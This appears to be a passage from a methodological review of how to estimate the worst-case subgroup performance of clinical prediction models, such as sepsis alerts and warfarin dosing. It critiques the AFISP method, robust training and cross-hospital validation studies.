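An adversary selecting by Brier score would pick the 50% group first, even though the model predicts that group's risk exactly. The last group, whose risk the model exaggerates elevenfold, would come a distant second. A hospital that banned the model for the worst-case subpopulation would therefore lose correct predictions for the patients whose outcomes are most uncertain, and would keep using the exaggerated predictions for the last group.

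Other losses have the same problem but with different patients. If the predicted risks are exact and the decision threshold is 10%, the weighted error is highest for patients whose risk is close to 10%, because acting and not acting carry about the same expected harm for them. Two developers could therefore find different worst-case subpopulations for the same perfect model by choosing different losses.

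### Comparing with what was achievable

One remedy is to subtract the loss the best possible model would have on the same patients. Nobody knows that loss, so a developer has to approximate it. Pfohl and colleagues subtract the loss from predicting a group's average risk for everyone in the group. They use a loss based on the logarithm of the predicted risk, but the idea also works for the Brier score. In the table above, the adjusted scores are 0, 0 and 0.04, and the adversary now picks the group with the wrong predictions.

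This adjustment assumes that the patients in a group can't be told apart. Suppose half the patients in the 50% group had an obvious infection and all developed sepsis, while none of the other half did. A good model could separate them, but a model that gave them all a 50% risk would still get an adjusted score of 0. A developer could instead train a more flexible model on the same characteristics and use its loss as the benchmark, but if that model also failed to separate the patients, the developer still wouldn't see the problem.

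A hospital may care more about whether the new model is better than the tool it already has. The developer can subtract the old tool's loss from the new model's loss for each patient, then search for the subpopulation where the difference is largest. With squared error, the irreducible part cancels because it is the same for both. Net benefit already works this way, with "no alerts" as the old tool. A model with exact risks that raises alerts at the agreed threshold can't have a negative net benefit in any subpopulation defined by the characteristics it uses. A clearly negative result therefore indicates wrong predictions or a badly placed alert threshold, not patients who are hard to predict.

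Subbaswamy and colleagues used a comparator differently. They evaluated qSOFA, a simple bedside score, on the subpopulations where their own model performed worst. This can miss the patients who would lose most from switching to the new model. Suppose the new model errs on 30% of one group and the old tool on 40%, while in a second group the new model errs on 12% and the old tool on 5%. The new model performs worst in the first group, but still makes fewer errors there than the old tool. Searching for the largest increase in error over the old tool would find the second group.

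A new model can perform better than a poor existing tool in every subpopulation and still miss most cases in some of them, so the hospital also needs to set a maximum acceptable loss for the new model. The comparison can include only patients whose records contain the old tool's inputs, which may exclude many patients. For sepsis, the most relevant comparator is often the doctor's own judgement, which hospitals rarely record as a prediction.

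## Which patients make up the worst case, and can the model be repaired for them?

A worst-case figure shows how badly a model could perform, but not for which patients. The worst groups are easy to identify when there are only groups A to E, but with dozens of characteristics, the worst-case subpopulation is a long list of patients for whom a regression predicts high losses. New patients aren't on that list, so doctors need a description they can apply to them, such as "patients with sepsis and anemia". They also need to know whether more data or better training would make the model safe for those patients.

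### Turning the worst case into named groups

In a 2024 study written with staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Subbaswamy and colleagues developed a method for identifying the patients in the worst case, called the Algorithmic Framework for Identifying Subgroups with Performance disparities (AFISP). The user supplies a finished model, evaluation data, a performance measure and the characteristics that can be used to define subgroups. AFISP works in four steps.

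1. Draw the model's stability curve.
2. Set a performance threshold, and take the largest worst-case subpopulation in which the model falls below it.
3. Train a second, simpler model to tell the patients in that subpopulation from everyone else. This model consists of if-then rules, and the condition in each rule, such as "sepsis and anemia", becomes a candidate group.
4. Keep the candidates where performance is significantly below the threshold and the average loss is well above that of other patients.

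Step 3 learns rules with a program called SIRUS, which grows many decision trees on random samples of the data and keeps only rules that recur in a minimum share of the trees (2.2% in the case study). A rule that depends on a few unusual patients will rarely recur. Step 4 also requires a group's average expected loss to exceed that of other patients by at least 0.4 standard deviations, because in a large group even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

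The rules describe the worst-case subpopulation only roughly. When Subbaswamy and colleagues set them to catch 80% of its members, the rules also caught about 14% of the patients outside it. Since nine times as many patients were outside as inside, about 60% of those caught didn't belong to the subpopulation.

### What AFISP found at Johns Hopkins

The case study used the deterioration model mentioned earlier, which makes its prediction from the first data on each admission. Deterioration meant death in hospital, an unexpected transfer to intensive care or a long stay there. The researchers built the model to imitate an alert system already used at 19 hospitals, so the results don't apply to the original. They trained it at one Johns Hopkins hospital and evaluated it on 60,998 encounters from all five hospitals in the network. They could define groups by 91 characteristics, including more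 than 80 diagnoses, age, sex and the circumstances of admission.

The model's AUROC was 0.986 over all patients and 0.919 in the worst 5%. The researchers set the threshold at 0.944, the AUROC of a simpler baseline model. The worst-case AUROC fell below that threshold when the subset shrank to about 10% of patients, and AFISP extracted 13 groups from that subset. The table shows six of them. Its last column is a rough calculation from the published intervals.

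| Group | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) | Standard errors below 0.944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 9 |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) | 6 |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 7 |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) | 4 |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) | 3 |
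| Nonspecific lung disease and no infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) | 2 |

Nine of the 13 groups combine two characteristics. Checking one diagnosis at a time would have shown an AUROC of 0.91 for sepsis, but not the 0.85 for sepsis with anemia.

Many of the 13 groups overlap. Eight involve nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure, and one of these, "acute respiratory failure and no bronchitis", has only 42 fewer patients than acute respiratory failure alone. A clinician would probably see three or four problems: failing lungs, sepsis, low oxygen, and arrival from a nursing home.

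### Searching every combination instead

Slice Finder, an older program, tests every group that one or two characteristics can define. It flagged 748 of the 34,716 such groups in the same data. Subbaswamy and colleagues report that the 748 include all 13 AFISP groups. This seems inconsistent with their settings, because they set Slice Finder to ignore groups of fewer than 400 patients, and two of the 13 are smaller. Most of the 748 resembled at least one AFISP group, and those that didn't had relatively high AUROCs, around 0.9 or more.

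To test whether Slice Finder or AFISP misses more, the researchers simulated 10,000 patients with ten yes-or-no characteristics each, then scrambled the outcomes of everyone with a particular pair of values, about a quarter of the data. They report that, over 50 trials, Slice Finder found this group 94.6% of the time and AFISP 83.4% (p = 0.073 for the difference).

Fifty trials can't produce 94.6%, since each trial counts for 2%. Both figures equal the midpoints of the confidence intervals for 49 and 43 successes out of 50, or 98% and 86%. If those were the counts, the usual test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.03, while Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives 0.06. Either way, AFISP probably misses more groups. The planted group was also easy to find, because it was large and the model did no better than chance in it, whereas the real groups made up 0.5%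 to 5% of patients.

AFISP's advantage over Slice Finder is speed. The number of two-way combinations grows with the square of the number of characteristics, from about 1,200 with 25 yes-or-no characteristics to about 50 million with 5,000. With three characteristics per group, 5,000 characteristics produce more than 160 billion combinations. Subbaswamy and colleagues timed both programs on 25 to 5,000 characteristics, using a server with 64 processor cores, and Slice Finder's running time grew much faster than AFISP's.

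However, the exhaustive search did finish with 91 characteristics. A hospital checking a model's safety has good reason to run that search when it can, and to use AFISP to reduce the results to a list clinicians can read. The stability curve can show that there is a group for which the model performs poorly, even when no rule describes that group.

### Are the groups real?

AFISP used the same patients to find its groups and to test them. The regression that picks the worst-case subpopulation is applied to each patient without using that patient's own loss, but the later steps undo this protection. Suppose the model, by chance, makes many mistakes on patients with anemia. Those mistakes push other patients with anemia into the worst case, SIRUS writes a rule for anemia, and the significance test is run on data that include the same mistakes. The AUROCs of the chosen groups are therefore probably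 somewhat too low.

Testing many groups adds to the problem. If a model performed exactly at the threshold in all 34,716 groups, about 1,700 would still look significantly worse at the 5% level. Subbaswamy and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. But they applied it to the rules that SIRUS had already selected, so it doesn't account for the combinations that SIRUS did not select.

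The test also seems to overstate the evidence. For each group, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap resamples, calculated the AUROC in each, and used a z-test to check whether these values were below 0.944. The standard deviation of the 100 values already estimates the standard error of the group's AUROC. A z-test that treats them as 100 separate observations divides it by 10, the square root of 100. With 10,000 resamples it would divide by 100, so drawing more resamples could make a result more significant without adding any patients.

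The published results fit this explanation. For patients with nonspecific lung disease and no infection, the 95% interval runs from 0.90 to 0.95, which includes the threshold, yet the reported p-value is below 0.0001. A p-value calculated from the interval would be about 0.03 before any correction.

Most of the findings still hold. The seven groups with AUROCs below 0.9 are more than five standard errors under the threshold, which is enough to remain significant after correcting for all 34,716 groups defined by one or two characteristics. The four groups with AUROCs of 0.92 or 0.93 are doubtful.

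A fresh sample would settle these doubts more simply. The groups would be fixed before anyone looked at the new patients, so their AUROCs would be free of selection bias and the correction would cover 13 tests. Setting aside half of the existing data would do the same, but it would leave about 280 patients for testing in the worst group. That group's interval would widen from about ±0.03 to ±0.04 and still be far below 0.944. Patients from another hospital network would be better because they would also show whether the groups exist outside Johns Hopkins, but Subbaswamy and colleagues had no such patients.

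### A hard group or a bad prediction?

Even when measured on new patients, a low AUROC in a group may reflect the mix of patients rather than a flaw in the model. AUROC tends to be lower among patients who resemble one another, and those with acute respiratory failure are all very ill. The study compares each group with a threshold of 0.944, the baseline model's AUROC across all patients, so it doesn't show whether the baseline model would have ranked the patients in that group any better.

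*Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* shows the same effect in reverse. A model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery had a much higher AUROC in Black patients than White patients, although Black patients were less than 5% of the sample. The gap shrank when the researchers matched the two groups on patient characteristics, and a second model gave the same result. A developer could match patients from an AFISP group with similarly ill patients outside it. If the gap closes, the group is hard to rank, and more data on those patients may not help.

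### Newer ways to audit subgroups

Some newer methods search for bad predictions directly. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes an "unfairness tree" that splits patients where predicted and observed risks diverge. If patients under 65 account for 30% of the deaths a model predicts but 40% of those that occur, the gap at age 65 is 10 percentage points. The method finds the largest gap across all ages, then shuffles the patients' outcomes and predictions together 500 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. It repeats this for each characteristic, splits on the one with the most significant gap, and starts again within each resulting group.

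In simulations with 1,000 patients and a perfectly calibrated model, the tree made a false split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When the model was miscalibrated, the tree detected the largest error 94% of the time but rarely detected a small one. The gap compares shares of the total, so the tree can't detect an error that affects everyone equally, such as doubling every patient's predicted risk. A developer would need an ordinary calibration check to find that kind of error.

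The tree can also account for treatment. If a model's warnings lead doctors to treat a group of patients effectively, fewer of them die, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate what would have happened without the treatment, which requires the records to contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

Neher and Wolfson tested six models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from a trial in the early 1990s. The models' overall AUROCs were similar, between about 0.78 and 0.82. For one model, the tree found 5,013 patients outside the US whose risk was underestimated. These patients had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. Unlike the AFISP study, this one kept 20% of patients for a final check. The groups' errors in those patients correlated strongly with their errors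 in the other 80%, particularly once groups of fewer than 50 were left out. They still call their group estimates exploratory, because no confidence interval yet accounts for the search for groups.

A search that targets AUROC would suit a developer who cares about ranking, since AFISP selects by loss and may overlook groups in which the model ranks patients badly. *SubROC* (2025) offers such a search and reports groups with unusually high AUROCs as well as low ones. For medical images, the characteristic that matters may not be in the records. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) groups chest images on which a model for detecting an enlarged heart behaves similarly, then uses the recorded data to work out what the patients have in common. The researchers checked the method by adding artificial marks to some images, which created groups for which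 they knew the model's true performance.

The error estimate for patients outside a flagged group also needs correcting. If ten groups of 100 patients each have a true error rate of 10%, the worst group will show a rate of about 14.6% by chance, and the other nine will average 9.5%. A developer who drops the worst group and reports 9.5% for the rest makes the model look better than it is, because their true error rate is still 10%. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026), which is about treatment effects, gives bounds for both the selected group and the remaining patients. Its method also limits how often a search declares any group when none exists. A similar method for prediction models would be useful to a hospital that wants to restrict a model to the patients it suits.

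Current practice is often cruder. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of a model that predicts death among intensive care patients, flagged five subgroups without correcting for the number it examined. Among age groups, patients aged 80 or over had the lowest AUROC, at 0.85 compared with 0.90 overall. They also had the highest death rate, so the lower AUROC could reflect that their risks are hard to rank. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends that audits report their statistical power and their correction for multiple tests, and it treats a flagged group as a reason to investigate further. It seems right to treat AFISP's groups the same way.

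### Repair by adding patients

A hospital may not have to exclude a group of patients if more training data can fix the model for them. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested this for patients with anemia and nonspecific lung disease. They kept the rest of the training data fixed, added increasing numbers of patients from the group, and retrained the model each time, averaging the results over ten random samples. The AUROC rose both in the group and over all patients. They conclude that collecting more data could largely close the performance gap.

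The extra patients may have improved the model because they came from new hospitals rather than because they belonged to the group. The original model was trained at only one hospital, and the added patients came from the other four, which also supplied many of the test patients. Retraining therefore added the first data on those hospitals' patients and practices. The study didn't compare this with adding the same number of ordinary patients from the four hospitals, which would have separated the two explanations. Some of the improvement could also be regression to the mean, since the group was chosen partly on errors that the original model made by chance on these test patients.

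The repair was also incomplete. With 2,000 training patients from the group, the model's AUROC for that group became comparable to its AUROC for many other groups on AFISP's list, which were all listed for falling below the threshold.

Finding 2,000 such patients is hard. They make up 0.9% of encounters, so a hospital would need about 217,000 admissions to find that many. This could take a single hospital decades, since the five Johns Hopkins hospitals together had roughly 244,000 encounters available for training from 2016 to 2021.

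### Training for the worst case

A cheaper option is to change how the model is trained on the existing data. Standard training minimizes the average loss, so a small group has little influence on the result. Distributionally robust optimization instead gives more weight to the groups with the highest current loss, much as the adversary does during evaluation.

Pfohl and colleagues tested this on five prediction tasks, using records of 212,140 patients at Stanford and two intensive care databases with 21,139 and 30,680 patients. They defined groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. They tried five versions of robust training, as well as training a separate model for each group, sampling the groups equally, and choosing among finished models by their performance in the worst group.

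Standard training on all patients almost always did as well as the alternatives or better, both overall and in each group. No alternative improved on it for predicting readmission within 30 days, and it did best in both databases for predicting death in intensive care.

The exceptions were small and mostly in calibration. In the Stanford model for predicting death in hospital, equal sampling cut the average calibration error for Black patients from 0.65 percentage points to about 0.30, and robust training gave a similar gain for patients aged 75 to 89. With so many comparisons, a few gains would appear by chance. When the groups were age bands, robust training also made predictions worse, especially for younger patients.

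One likely reason is that a flexible model trained on many patients can already fit each group separately. If 30% of a group's patients die, the best single prediction for them is 30%, whether the group counts once or ten times in training. Extra weight matters only when the model can't fit every group at once. Robust training may also put the weight on the wrong groups. At Stanford, the highest losses were mostly in the groups with the most deaths, because their outcomes were more uncertain.

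These results apply most directly to large datasets and flexible models. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that robust training might help more with simpler models or smaller samples, and that checking groups defined by one characteristic can miss groups defined by two where the model performs worse. They did not test robust training on groups such as patients with both anemia and nonspecific lung disease. For a fixed dataset, though, they expect little from robust training and recommend collecting data from more patients in the affected group or recording information that makes the outcome easier to predict.

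Methods meant to protect a model from changes over time did no better. *Domain generalization* looks for relations that hold in several periods or hospitals, in the hope that they will hold in the next one. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* also uses data from new patients, but not their outcomes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested both on intensive care patients, using data from 2008–2016 to train the models and data from 2017–2019 to test them. The models predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator.

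Some of the resulting models were slightly better than standard training and some slightly worse. For sepsis, the adaptation method that the study presents as representative had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 68%, compared with 76% and 68% for standard training. (The study gives the AUROC differences as −0.003 to 0.050 without stating their direction. It calls all of them relatively small and concludes that the methods failed, so 0.050 is probably a loss.)

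Newer data helped much more. Standard training on 2008–2016 instead of 2008–2010 raised the AUROC on patients from 2017–2019 by up to 0.049. Training on patients from 2017–2019 raised it by up to another 0.071, even though there were fewer than half as many of them to train on. So in at least one task, how recent the data was mattered more than how much there was. A new hospital rarely has such data when it installs a model.

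### Repair by finding the cause

A more recent result suggests that repair works best when someone first finds out what went wrong. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* compares a model's errors at an old and a new site. It uses one part of the data to find a group in which errors have risen by more than a set amount, and the rest to test whether the rise is real. Splitting the data avoids AFISP's problem of testing a group on the same patients used to find it, but reduces statistical power somewhat. The user must choose in advance the smallest rise and the smallest group worth acting on. In simulations with 8,000 people from each site, the method detected a change in outcomes confined to one group 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two general-purpose tests.

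When the study's readmission model moved to a safety-net hospital, its accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points on average and by 15.4 points in one group that made up 42% of the new patients. The method pointed to the number of earlier emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected this, the test no longer showed a significant loss of accuracy from the change in patient mix. They needed no retraining method, and adding more patients with the wrong visit count might have hidden the mistake.

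The same study also compared ways of retraining, using a model that predicts public health insurance from census data. The model came from Nebraska and had an AUROC of 0.69 in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised this to 0.73, and retraining it only for the affected group, using only the demographic variables that had shifted, raised it to 0.75. The intervals overlap, so the overall difference could be due to chance. But retraining for everyone also created a new problem in one group, where that model's AUROC was 0.42 (interval 0.25 to 0.59), compared with 0.66 (0.47 to 0.84) for the targeted version. The researchers chose that group because the model retrained for everyone did badly there, which exaggerates the gap.

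Repairing a model may change which patients make up its worst case. After every repair, the developer has to search again, using data from patients who were not used to find the original group or retrain the model. Until the model performs acceptably on the worst case found in that search, the hospital has no evidence that the repair has removed the need to restrict the model's use.

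## Do the estimates match what happens at a new hospital?

Subbaswamy and colleagues compared a worst-case estimate with the model's actual accuracy at a second hospital, and the two were close. This is encouraging, but one pair of similar hospitals can't show how often such estimates are right. The other evidence, which is indirect, suggests that worst-case estimates may be more useful for choosing between models than for forecasting a model's error at a particular hospital, and that hospitals often differ in more ways than an estimate allows for.

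### Two hospitals with different testing habits

The researchers used records of 278,947 emergency department encounters over four years at Hospital A. They held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained sepsis models on the rest. Their main model, which they call classical, was a random forest that averaged the predictions of 1,000 decision trees. Its inputs were age, sex, three vital signs, the results of two blood tests (white cell count and lactate), and whether doctors had ordered each test.

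Doctors ordered lactate about twice as often at Hospital B, in the same network. Otherwise the two hospitals looked much alike.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 278,947 | 96,574 |
| Patients with sepsis | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Women | 42% | 39% |
| Patients with a lactate test | 11% | 23% |
| Patients with a white cell count | 73% | 72% |

Using only the evaluation data from Hospital A, the researchers estimated the model's accuracy in worst-case subpopulations that made up smaller and smaller shares of that data. They let test ordering shift and held demographics and disease status fixed. The smaller the subpopulation, the higher the proportion of tested patients in it. When the subpopulation was 39% of the data, 23% of its patients had been tested, the same proportion as at Hospital B. The researchers therefore expected the model's accuracy at Hospital B to be at least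 as high as their estimate for that subpopulation.

They then ran the model on Hospital B's patients. Its accuracy was lower than at Hospital A and roughly equal to the estimate, well within the 95% confidence interval. (They show the match on a graph and don't give the two accuracies as numbers.)

The researchers matched the share to Hospital B's testing rate without using any of the hospital's outcomes, so they did not fit the forecast to the results. A hospital can count its lactate orders before it buys a model, so a real buyer could make the same forecast.

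### How much one match can show

The theory doesn't guarantee that Hospital B's accuracy would be at least as high as the estimate. A share of 39% covers a hospital only if testing is at most 2.6 times as common there in every group of patients with the same age, sex and disease status. Testing was 2.1 times as common overall, so Hospital B was within the limit if the increase was fairly even across groups, but not if testing tripled among, for example, older men without sepsis. The study gives only the overall rates, so we can't tell whether Hospital B was within the limit.

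If Hospital B was within the limit, its accuracy should probably have been higher than the estimate. In the worst case, septic patients get fewer tests and healthy ones get more, but Hospital B's doctors presumably still tested septic patients more often than others. The two figures may be close because there are so few septic patients that nearly all of the worst case comes from testing healthy ones more, which Hospital B also did. Alternatively, something else may have lowered accuracy at Hospital B.

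The higher sepsis rate at Hospital B could have lowered the model's accuracy. The estimate assumed sepsis would stay at 2.1% of patients, but the rate there was 2.8%. A model that missed every case would lose 0.7 percentage points of accuracy from this difference alone, and one that missed half would lose about 0.35. The researchers describe the effect of doubled testing as small, so the additional sepsis cases might account for much of the drop, in which case the estimate was close partly by luck.

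The match was also easy to achieve. Suppose the model was right for about 98% of patients, as it would have been if it had never raised an alert. With 10,000 evaluation patients, the interval at a share of 39% would then extend about 0.4 percentage points on either side. Any result in that range, which is nearly one point wide, would have counted as a match, and the real difference between the hospitals may have been no larger than that.

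Accuracy is also a poor measure of missed cases when sepsis is this rare. For patients who developed sepsis, the model used data up to the onset, but for the others it used everything up to discharge, including measurements from after they had recovered. A live alert has to work before anyone knows whether a patient will develop sepsis, so its performance at Hospital B could have been quite different.

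The test conditions were also favourable. Hospitals in one network are more likely to share laboratory methods, record systems and treatment protocols. The researchers knew that the hospitals differed mainly in test ordering, and they allowed for that difference. A developer sending a model to an unfamiliar hospital may not know which difference matters.

### Other uses of the Hospital A estimate

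Subbaswamy and colleagues also trained a robust model, which they tried to make insensitive to doctors' testing habits. They first estimated how likely doctors were to test each patient, given the patient's disease status, age and sex. They then weighted each patient by one divided by the probability of the decision the doctors made, whether to test or not. If doctors test 60% of septic patients and 10% of healthy ones, a tested septic patient counts 1.7 times and an untested one 2.5 times. A tested healthy patient counts 10 times and an untested one 1.1 times. After weighting, tested patients make up half of both the septic and the healthy group, so knowing that a doctor ordered the test no longer helps to predict sepsis.

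The robust model was more accurate in its worst-case subpopulation than the classical model was in its own, and its lead grew as the subpopulations got smaller. The lead was statistically significant only when they made up 10% of patients or less. Since 11% of Hospital A's patients had the test, a subpopulation that small can consist almost entirely of tested patients. The clear advantage therefore applies to hospitals that test nearly everyone, which Hospital B did not. The study reports accuracy at Hospital B only for the classical model, so it doesn't show whether the robust model kept its advantage on real patients at another hospital.

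The researchers also compared the classical model with qSOFA, a bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Even in the subpopulations where the classical model performed worst, it was significantly more accurate than qSOFA, whatever share of patients those subpopulations made up. They concluded that the model was safe relative to the standard of care under a variety of testing patterns.

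That conclusion seems too strong. A model that never raised an alert would also be more accurate than qSOFA, unless more than half of qSOFA's alerts were correct. Because disease status was fixed, that model would be 97.9% accurate in every subpopulation, and its stability curve would be flat. The comparison suggests that the classical model made fewer mistakes than qSOFA overall, but it doesn't show that the classical model found as many patients with sepsis.

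Finally, the researchers looked for conditions in which the classical model might be unsafe. In smaller worst-case subpopulations, the correlation between having sepsis and getting a lactate test was lower. They concluded that the model would perform worse at hospitals that test widely than at those that test selectively. This makes sense because at a hospital that tests everyone, a lactate order isn't a sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

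They also found that doubling the testing rate lowered accuracy only slightly, and judged the model safe under a wide range of testing patterns. A hospital that tests every patient would be far outside the range they checked, because raising the testing rate from 11% to 100% is a ninefold increase. An increase that large requires a subpopulation share of 11% or less, and Hospital B's result gives no evidence about estimates for shares that small.

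### Choosing between models

Li and colleagues used worst-case estimates to compare four warfarin dosing models on the 4,788 patients described earlier. Two were forms of linear regression, and the others were a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. Earlier research had found that linear regression did better on average than several more complex methods. To check whether it also did well in smaller groups, they let every recorded characteristic shift, including genes, other illnesses and medication.

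Linear regression closely matched the other models, even at a share of 5%. However, every model did much worse at that share, with losses up to six times the average. Because the loss is the squared error, this corresponds to errors about 2.4 times as large. The estimate at that share depends on about 240 patients, and the experiment had no data from other clinics to test whether a sixfold rise ever happens in practice.

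Their second experiment wasn't medical, but it did include later data. Four neural networks sorted satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. Li and colleagues estimated worst-case loss from 11,483 images taken up to 2013, allowing for shifts in recorded details such as region, year and cloud cover. They then tested the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Loss, older images | Loss, newer images | Accuracy, older images | Accuracy, newer images | Loss, newer images of Africa | Accuracy, newer images of Africa |
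|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 61% | 56% | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 61% | 53% | 5.41 | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 59% | 51% | 4.46 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 61% | 53% | 5.61 | 31% |

A developer comparing average losses on the older images would have chosen DenseNet IRM, but comparing worst-case losses would have led them to CLIP WiSE-FT, which did best on the newer images by every measure in the table. CLIP WiSE-FT's average loss on the newer images was only slightly lower than DenseNet IRM's, but the gap was large in Africa, where all four models were least accurate.

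One good choice among four models is limited evidence, since a random choice would succeed a quarter of the time. Earlier studies had found that CLIP models perform well on unfamiliar images, including images from this collection, so a well-informed developer might have chosen one without the estimates. Li and colleagues don't compare the size of the estimated worst-case loss with the loss on the newer images. The experiment therefore gives some support for using the estimates to rank models, but almost none for using them to predict how large the loss will be.

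Ranking models by worst-case risk is easier than estimating the risk itself. If a developer chooses too large a subpopulation share, or a regression that smooths too heavily, the estimates will probably be too low for every model but may still rank the models correctly. A correct ranking would be enough for a hospital choosing between two sepsis models, but not for one that needs to know whether either model's risk is within its tolerance.

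### Larger differences between hospitals

Other studies have found much larger differences between hospitals than the one between Hospitals A and B. Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, studied models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at three German hospitals. They trained a separate version of each model on each hospital's records, and the hospitals used these versions in daily care. Because the system stored the patient data behind every live prediction, the researchers could run one hospital's model on another hospital's data without installing it there.

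At the hospitals where they were trained, the models did almost as well in live use as on past records, with an average AUROC at discharge of 0.942 compared with 0.948. On patients from the other hospitals, the average fell to 0.863. The kidney injury model from a heart and diabetes centre had the largest drop, 20.5 percentage points, on patients in Stuttgart, where the delirium model from the same centre dropped only 3.2 points. So a developer can't set one level of difference for a pair of hospitals and use it for every model.

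Sun and colleagues suggest several causes for the fall, including differences in disease rates, working practices and what the hospitals record, but they don't measure how much each contributed. The outcomes came from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, so some of the fall may also reflect coding habits. A heart centre probably sees few or no patients of some kinds that are common elsewhere, and a worst-case estimate can't cover patients who are missing from its data.

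Lyons and colleagues examined why the performance of Epic's original sepsis model varied between nine networked hospitals in the research letter *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023). They used more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

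These are differences in patient mix, so a worst-case estimate might have warned of them. A developer with data from one hospital could have let the rates of cancer and other illnesses vary, then checked whether the model did worse when both rose. But nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of characteristics that tend to occur together, and hospitals with sicker patients may also test and treat them differently.

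Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2026 study of Epic's second version. Sepsis occurred in 5.9% of encounters at Michigan and 7.1% in Oregon, the two large referral centres with the lowest AUROCs, compared with 3.7% at Emory and 2.2% at MetroHealth. A higher sepsis rate alone doesn't lower the AUROC, so it probably accompanies something else that does, such as more complicated illness.

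A developer could easily have missed these differences by choosing the wrong shifting variables. At all four health systems, the median age was between 46 and 52 and 53% to 57% of patients were women, so an estimate that let only age and sex shift would have predicted nearly the same performance at each. Length of stay distinguishes the systems much better, with a median of about a day at Michigan and Oregon and about five hours at the other two.

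Part of this pattern arises because the researchers counted a stay as flagged if any score during it crossed the threshold. The median patient had 93 scores at Michigan but 11 at MetroHealth, so Michigan's patients had many more chances to set off a false alert. This can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC still ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 across hospitals when the researchers judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. Which hospital does worse can also depend on the measure. When the researchers judged each score by whether sepsis followed at any time during the stay, Emory's AUROC fell to 0.76, below Oregon's 0.79.

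None of these comparisons between hospitals included a worst-case estimate. The 2024 Johns Hopkins study by Subbaswamy and colleagues included one, but it reports a single stability curve for all five hospitals together, so it can't show whether a curve from one hospital would have predicted the results at the other four. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies cited here checks worst-case estimates against several unseen hospitals. Such a test may exist, and only a systematic search could rule it out.

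### A different mix or a changed relation?

A worst-case estimate generally can't account for a change in how patients' data relate to the disease. Its value therefore depends on whether hospitals differ more often in that relation or in their mix of patients.

Separating the effect of a different patient mix from the effect of changed error rates within groups requires outcomes from both hospitals. In the earlier example with groups A to E, one hospital's different mix raised the expected error from 6.2% to about 10%, and the worst-case estimate was 11.5%. If the observed error there is 14%, the remaining four or so percentage points come from higher error rates within the groups, and the worst-case estimate was too low.

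Neither Sun and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues divide their results in this way. Subbaswamy and colleagues could have done something similar for Hospital B by reweighting Hospital A's patients to match Hospital B's testing rates in each group. This would have given a single predicted accuracy instead of a lower limit, and any gap between the predicted and actual accuracy would have suggested a cause other than test ordering.

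There is some evidence that the relation between predictors and outcome varies even within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared septic and other patients in nine hospital services. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, but in intensive care only 37.7% did. Several routine measurements, including white cell count and creatinine, did not separate septic patients from others in some services. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine.

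Simple scores with fixed rules became worse at ranking patients in services where the scores' components were less informative, while machine learning models were more stable. The percentages may exaggerate how much the associations changed, because a service with few septic patients will show fewer statistically significant associations even if the underlying associations are the same.

The same difference between hospitals can count as a changed relation or a different mix, depending on what the developer records. Suppose another hospital has more intensive care patients. If the data include each patient's service, this is a change of mix, and a worst-case estimate with service among the shifting variables can cover it. If the data don't include service, white cell count will appear less closely related to sepsis at the new hospital. Recording more about patients can therefore extend what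 an estimate covers, but the developer needs more patients to estimate the conditional risk well.

Some differences between hospitals would remain no matter how much the developer recorded about patients at one of them. As described earlier, the readmission model's two hospitals extracted emergency visits differently, and Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. In Jin and colleagues' social-science experiments, participants' characteristics also did not explain the differences between sites.

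These examples show that changes other than patient mix can matter a great deal, but not how often they matter most. Researchers are more likely to investigate a model that failed at a new hospital than one that worked there, so the published cases may make unexpected causes of failure look more common than they are.

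## How does an estimate become a limit on use?

Before a hospital can use a stability curve to decide whether to switch a model on, someone has to turn the curve into a deployment limit. This is a stated condition on patients, setting or practice, and staff don't use the model outside it. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a subpopulation in which a model performs badly could be included in a "warning label" for the model's users. The label is useful only if it states a condition that staff can check.

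One workable order of decisions is:

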